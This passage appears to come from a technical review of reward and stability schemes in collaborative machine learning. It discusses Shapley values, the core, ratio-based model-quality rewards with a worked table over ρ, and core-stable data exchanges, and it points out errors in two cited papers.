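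Some shortcuts change the rule. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has language-model agents negotiate payments for joint tasks. In its two-agent example, one agent bears a cost of 1 so that the other can gain 10, and the paper correctly gives each a Shapley value of 4.5. But its general formula replaces an agent's contribution to every smaller group with its contribution to the full group. This formula would pay each agent 9, although the two have only 9 to share.

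### Rewards that can be copied

A member who receives a copy of a model takes nothing away from the others. In the heart-disease example, all three units could use the joint model, which detects 85.7% of sick patients, more than any of them could detect alone. The core is empty only if they have to divide that detection rate among themselves as if it were money.

When the rewards are copies of a model, the budget constraint x(N) = v(N) no longer applies. Instead, no member can receive a model better than v(N), and at least one should receive a model of that quality. The stability condition also changes, because a group S that leaves can give every member a copy of quality v(S). It therefore has a reason to leave only if v(S) is better than what *each* of its members has now.

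Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, build on a scheme that Rachael Sim and colleagues proposed in 2020, which gives members models of different quality:

$$r_i=\left(\frac{\varphi_i}{\varphi_{\max}}\right)^{\rho}v(N).$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is member i's measured contribution, φ<sub>max</sub> is the largest contribution, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Model quality is proportional to contribution when ρ = 1, and everyone gets the best model when ρ = 0. Sim and colleagues measured contributions by the ordinary Shapley value. Filter and colleagues average the *percentage* by which a member improves each coalition it joins, and count the first member to join as adding nothing.

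An example shows why ρ needs adjusting. Suppose a model's quality is the square root of the amount of data it is trained on, as in Filter and colleagues' simulation. One member has 7 units of data and two have 1 unit each, so the joint model is trained on 9 units and has quality 3. A small member could reach quality 1 alone, and the two small members could reach 1.41 together.

| ρ | Large member's model | Each small member's model | Who would leave? |
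|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | Either small member |
| 0.48 | 3 | 1.00 | The two small members together |
| 0.33 | 3 | 1.41 | Nobody |

Filter and colleagues prove that lowering ρ far enough always makes full cooperation stable, given that more data never make a model worse.

The ratio-based measure rewards small contributors more than the ordinary Shapley value does. In a simulation with seven members, it gave them better models and gave large contributors slightly worse ones. Filter and colleagues mistakenly argue for it by claiming that the ordinary Shapley value would reward raising accuracy from 90% to 92% more than raising it from 10% to 20%. The second improvement is also larger in percentage points, so both measures reward it more.

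Since ρ = 0 is always stable, the instability comes entirely from handing out worse copies of the model. Doing so gives members a reason to contribute more data, which nobody would have if everyone got the best model regardless. But it leaves the small members with poorer predictions and doesn't benefit the large member unless the members compete with each other.

Data can be copied for free, but sharing it can expose private information or help a rival. In *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) study organisations that let one another train on part of their data without making payments. They prove that if each additional piece of data brings a smaller gain to the organisation using it and does more harm to the one sharing it, there is always an exchange from which no group would withdraw. If either condition fails, such an exchange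 may not exist, even with three organisations. They also prove that finding a stable exchange is hard in the worst case, although in their simulations the number of steps grew only in proportion to the number of organisations.
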